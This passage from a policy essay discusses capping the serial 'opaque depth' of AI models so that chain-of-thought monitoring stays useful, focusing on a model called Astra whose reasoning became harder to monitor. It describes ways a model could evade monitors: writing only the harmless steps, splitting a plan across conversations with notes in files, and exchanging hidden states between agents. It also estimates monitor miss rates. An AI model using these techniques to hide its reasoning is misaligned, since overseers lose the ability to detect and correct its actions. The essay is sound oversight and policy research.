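| The essay on Astra | Somewhere below 10–20 times GPT-4's depth | A guess about planning against oversight |
| Nanda | Twice GPT-4's layers is tolerable | A personal judgement |
| Irving | Well below 100 layers | What circuit complexity can support |

None of these lines is based on a measurement of how many steps a particular harm takes. The closest is a rough calculation by Joey Yudelson, cited in the essay on Astra. It suggests that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. By the estimate in the last section, that many extra layers would lengthen the no-CoT time horizon more than a hundredfold. If both estimates are even roughly right, evading monitors depends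 much less on depth than solving mathematics problems does. A moderate increase in depth would then be less alarming, but a moderate cut would also add very little safety.

### What a loose limit can still do

A limit can exclude some designs even if it can't be used to prove anything about a particular harm. If the 80-layer model fed its hidden states back for 10,000 tokens, its opaque depth would be about 71 million steps. The deepest open model that reasons in text has an opaque depth of at most 17,000 steps, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. A limit anywhere between 50,000 and several million steps would therefore allow models that reason in text and exclude the one that feeds back its hidden states, so it hardly matters that the counting methods disagree by a factor of two or three.

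This works because there is a gap to put the limit in. Looped models may fill it. Two loops, then four, then eight would take a model from ordinary depths towards extreme ones with no obvious place to stop. (Irving predicted that OpenAI would defend Astra by pointing out that it still emits a token every so often, and his complaint about fake bounds was a reply to that defence.)

A regulator might instead set a relative limit, such as at most twice the depth of some well-known open model. Nobody would need to know k, because the limit would be based on experience. People have monitored models of about that depth for years and have some idea of what goes wrong. Sheffield and colleagues forecast that ordinary scaling will take three to four years to double depth, so the limit would give researchers some time to study each increase.

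Astra suggests that a limit of twice GPT-4's depth wouldn't give much protection on its own. If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra would have met that limit. Yet it can do far more without writing than earlier models, and OpenAI found that its chain of thought is substantially less useful to monitors. OpenAI believes that changes to the architecture did not cause this drop, which would mean that monitorability can fall a long way while depth stays within the limit. If the changes did cause it, then allowing twice GPT-4's depth was already too much.

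### Does the text give the plan away?

Mowshowitz disputes OpenAI's suggestion that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks it can do without a chain of thought. Even when a task requires written reasoning, the model may be able to write down only the harmless parts and work out the incriminating parts without writing them.

A model could write down only the harmless part of its work, as with the hidden security hole in the first section, and this is a problem for the whole argument.

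Irving also complains that people say they monitor the chain of thought without discussing error rates. To see why the rates matter and how they interact with depth, suppose, using invented numbers, that a plan takes 40 steps and a monitor has a 30% chance of noticing each time the model writes down part of it.

- A model that can do 4 steps per forward pass needs ten passes and has to write something down at least nine times in between. The monitor misses all nine with a probability of 0.7⁹, or 4%.
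- A model that can do 20 steps per pass needs two passes and has to write something down once. The monitor misses it 70% of the time.

On these assumptions, a lower depth limit helps a lot, even though neither model can work out the whole plan without writing some of it down. A limit can be useful without meeting Irving's standard if the developer knows the other numbers. But the calculation treats the monitor's nine chances as independent. If the model writes down only train times, a monitor that fails to recognize their significance once will probably fail all nine times.

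A plan is harder to detect when its steps are spread over many separate outputs. A model might do a little of the work in each of 20 conversations and leave notes for itself in ordinary files. The opaque depth stays the same because the notes are text, but a monitor that reads one conversation at a time may never see enough of the plan to recognise it. The safety case would have to cover monitors that read the notes and conversations together, and testers would have to measure how often those monitors miss such plans.

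The safety case also requires that someone can read the text. OpenAI hides the raw chain of thought from its customers, and Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that the main reason is to protect it from pressure to look good. Outsiders get summaries instead. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks in AISI's tests. A company that builds a product on Astra therefore can't rely on reading the text itself and has to trust OpenAI's monitors.

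### Declaring and checking a limit

Redwood Research's September 2026 proposal is the most detailed plan for making depth figures public. Under it, companies would publish the depth of their models, have an outside party verify it, and state their own policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning, but the proposal doesn't set a limit.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes that the company never intends to release. They would include unreleased models because companies often use their strongest models internally first, and because a bad architecture is easier to abandon before a whole product line depends on it. The company would publish the greatest depth of any covered model in real use and the depth of the covered models its staff use most, both as multiples of an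 open model's depth.

Besides reporting depth, companies would test what their models can do without a chain of thought, after fine-tuning them to do their best, and compare the result with overall ability. The two normally rise together, so if a new method raised the score without a chain of thought by much more than usual, that would be a warning at any depth. Companies would also disclose whether their agents exchange hidden states, because some ways of sharing a KV cache could let agents communicate without anyone reading their messages, while adding little depth.

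Every six months or so, and whenever a new architecture greatly increased depth, outside experts would see the unredacted evidence on how well monitors work, run their own experiments and publish their findings. They would need more time than AISI had with Astra, which was too little to finish testing how well monitors work when the model acts as an agent.

The obvious objection to disclosing a ratio of depths is trade secrecy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, argues that publishing technical methods helps other developers build stronger models sooner, so the public interest in any particular disclosure has to be extraordinary. But a ratio of depths reveals much less than a method. Redwood Research thinks that verifiers wouldn't need to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who could also contact them confidentially if the company's account was false.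 This is weaker than inspecting the code, since it depends on an employee noticing a false figure and being willing to report it. Alternatively, an auditor could watch the company run a depth calculator on its own code and take away only the result.

Either method can establish a model's current depth. Loops make its future depth harder to know, because a company might increase the number of loops after a regulator has approved the model. Sheffield and colleagues think the greatest depth used in practice matters most, but that the greatest depth at which the model could readily run and still perform well could also be informative. For a looped model, a limit should apply to that second figure. To find it, testers would have to add loops, perhaps fine-tune the model a little, and see where it stops improving. Approval should also lapse if the company changes what the model's early loops can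 read from the cache, or gives the model a memory that isn't text, since either change can raise the depth of a whole answer without adding loops.

Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, compares the present situation to arguing about a public company's finances on social media instead of reading its audited accounts. He wants legislation that lets independent experts examine architectural decisions and report their views to the government and the public.

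### What developers and regulators have committed to

OpenAI has come closest to promising a limit. In its system card for Astra, the company writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the company didn't explain how it might define the limit. The promise also covers monitoring in general, and OpenAI writes that it could keep its models monitorable in other ways, such as by reading their internal activity. It could therefore build a much deeper model without breaking this promise. Pachocki's "factor of two" describes OpenAI's models as of September and is not a commitment about later ones.

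In his essay a few days later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and that the company would hold back further scaling on its own if it had to. He also called for safety cases for more capable models and for widely mandated safety bars, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had been talking to external organisations about possible concrete standards.

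Some of his colleagues have asked for an agreement between companies. Korbak wants the leading developers to commit to never training a frontier-scale model that is recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wants them to agree on shared bounds for monitorability. Both are employees speaking for themselves, and neither gives a number.

Developers may already have a duty in Europe to report how monitorable their models are. The 2025 position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, which Pachocki co-wrote, asked developers to evaluate and publish this. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI turns that request into a filing to the AI Office, which supervises such models. The filings would let a regulator compare models, but a duty to report does not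 require any particular level of monitorability, let alone limit serial depth.

The EU's AI Act also requires logging for high-risk systems, such as safety components of regulated products, so that people can monitor the risks. The Stack suggests that Astra's lower monitorability could be an obstacle for European organisations. The logging requirement seems unlikely to be the reason, because a log can be complete without containing any of the reasoning the model did between tokens. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicised AISI's findings about Astra but said it was too early to call them a trend.

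### Which role the evidence permits

A safety case can't rest on a depth limit alone. The developer would need a lower bound on k, a reliable way to convert layers into steps, and a monitor with known error rates, and currently has none of these. A limit strict enough to avoid most of these problems would rule out the models the safety case is meant to cover.

A limit can be a supporting premise in a safety case that rests mainly on tests. Suppose testers fine-tune a model to carry out a particular kind of sabotage without a chain of thought, and it fails by a wide margin. That result applies only to the model as tested, so if the company later doubles the number of loops, it no longer has evidence about the model it is running. A verified limit on depth that covers the highest usable setting would prevent the result from becoming obsolete in this way. The case would still need evidence that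 monitors catch attempts the model reasons through in writing. It would also need separate safeguards against harms that take little planning, such as monitoring actions and restricting access.

Depth is most useful as a warning sign. A company can calculate it before training, when the design is still easy to change, and a large increase is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly. Sheffield and colleagues forecast that ordinary scaling will increase depth by about 22% a year, so a company might require new tests whenever depth rises by more than 50% within a year. It's unclear whether Astra crossed that threshold, because OpenAI hasn't published the depths of its earlier models. Astra's mathematics results without a chain of thought were clearly above the trend, so an unusual jump in that score should trigger the same tests even if depth hasn't changed.
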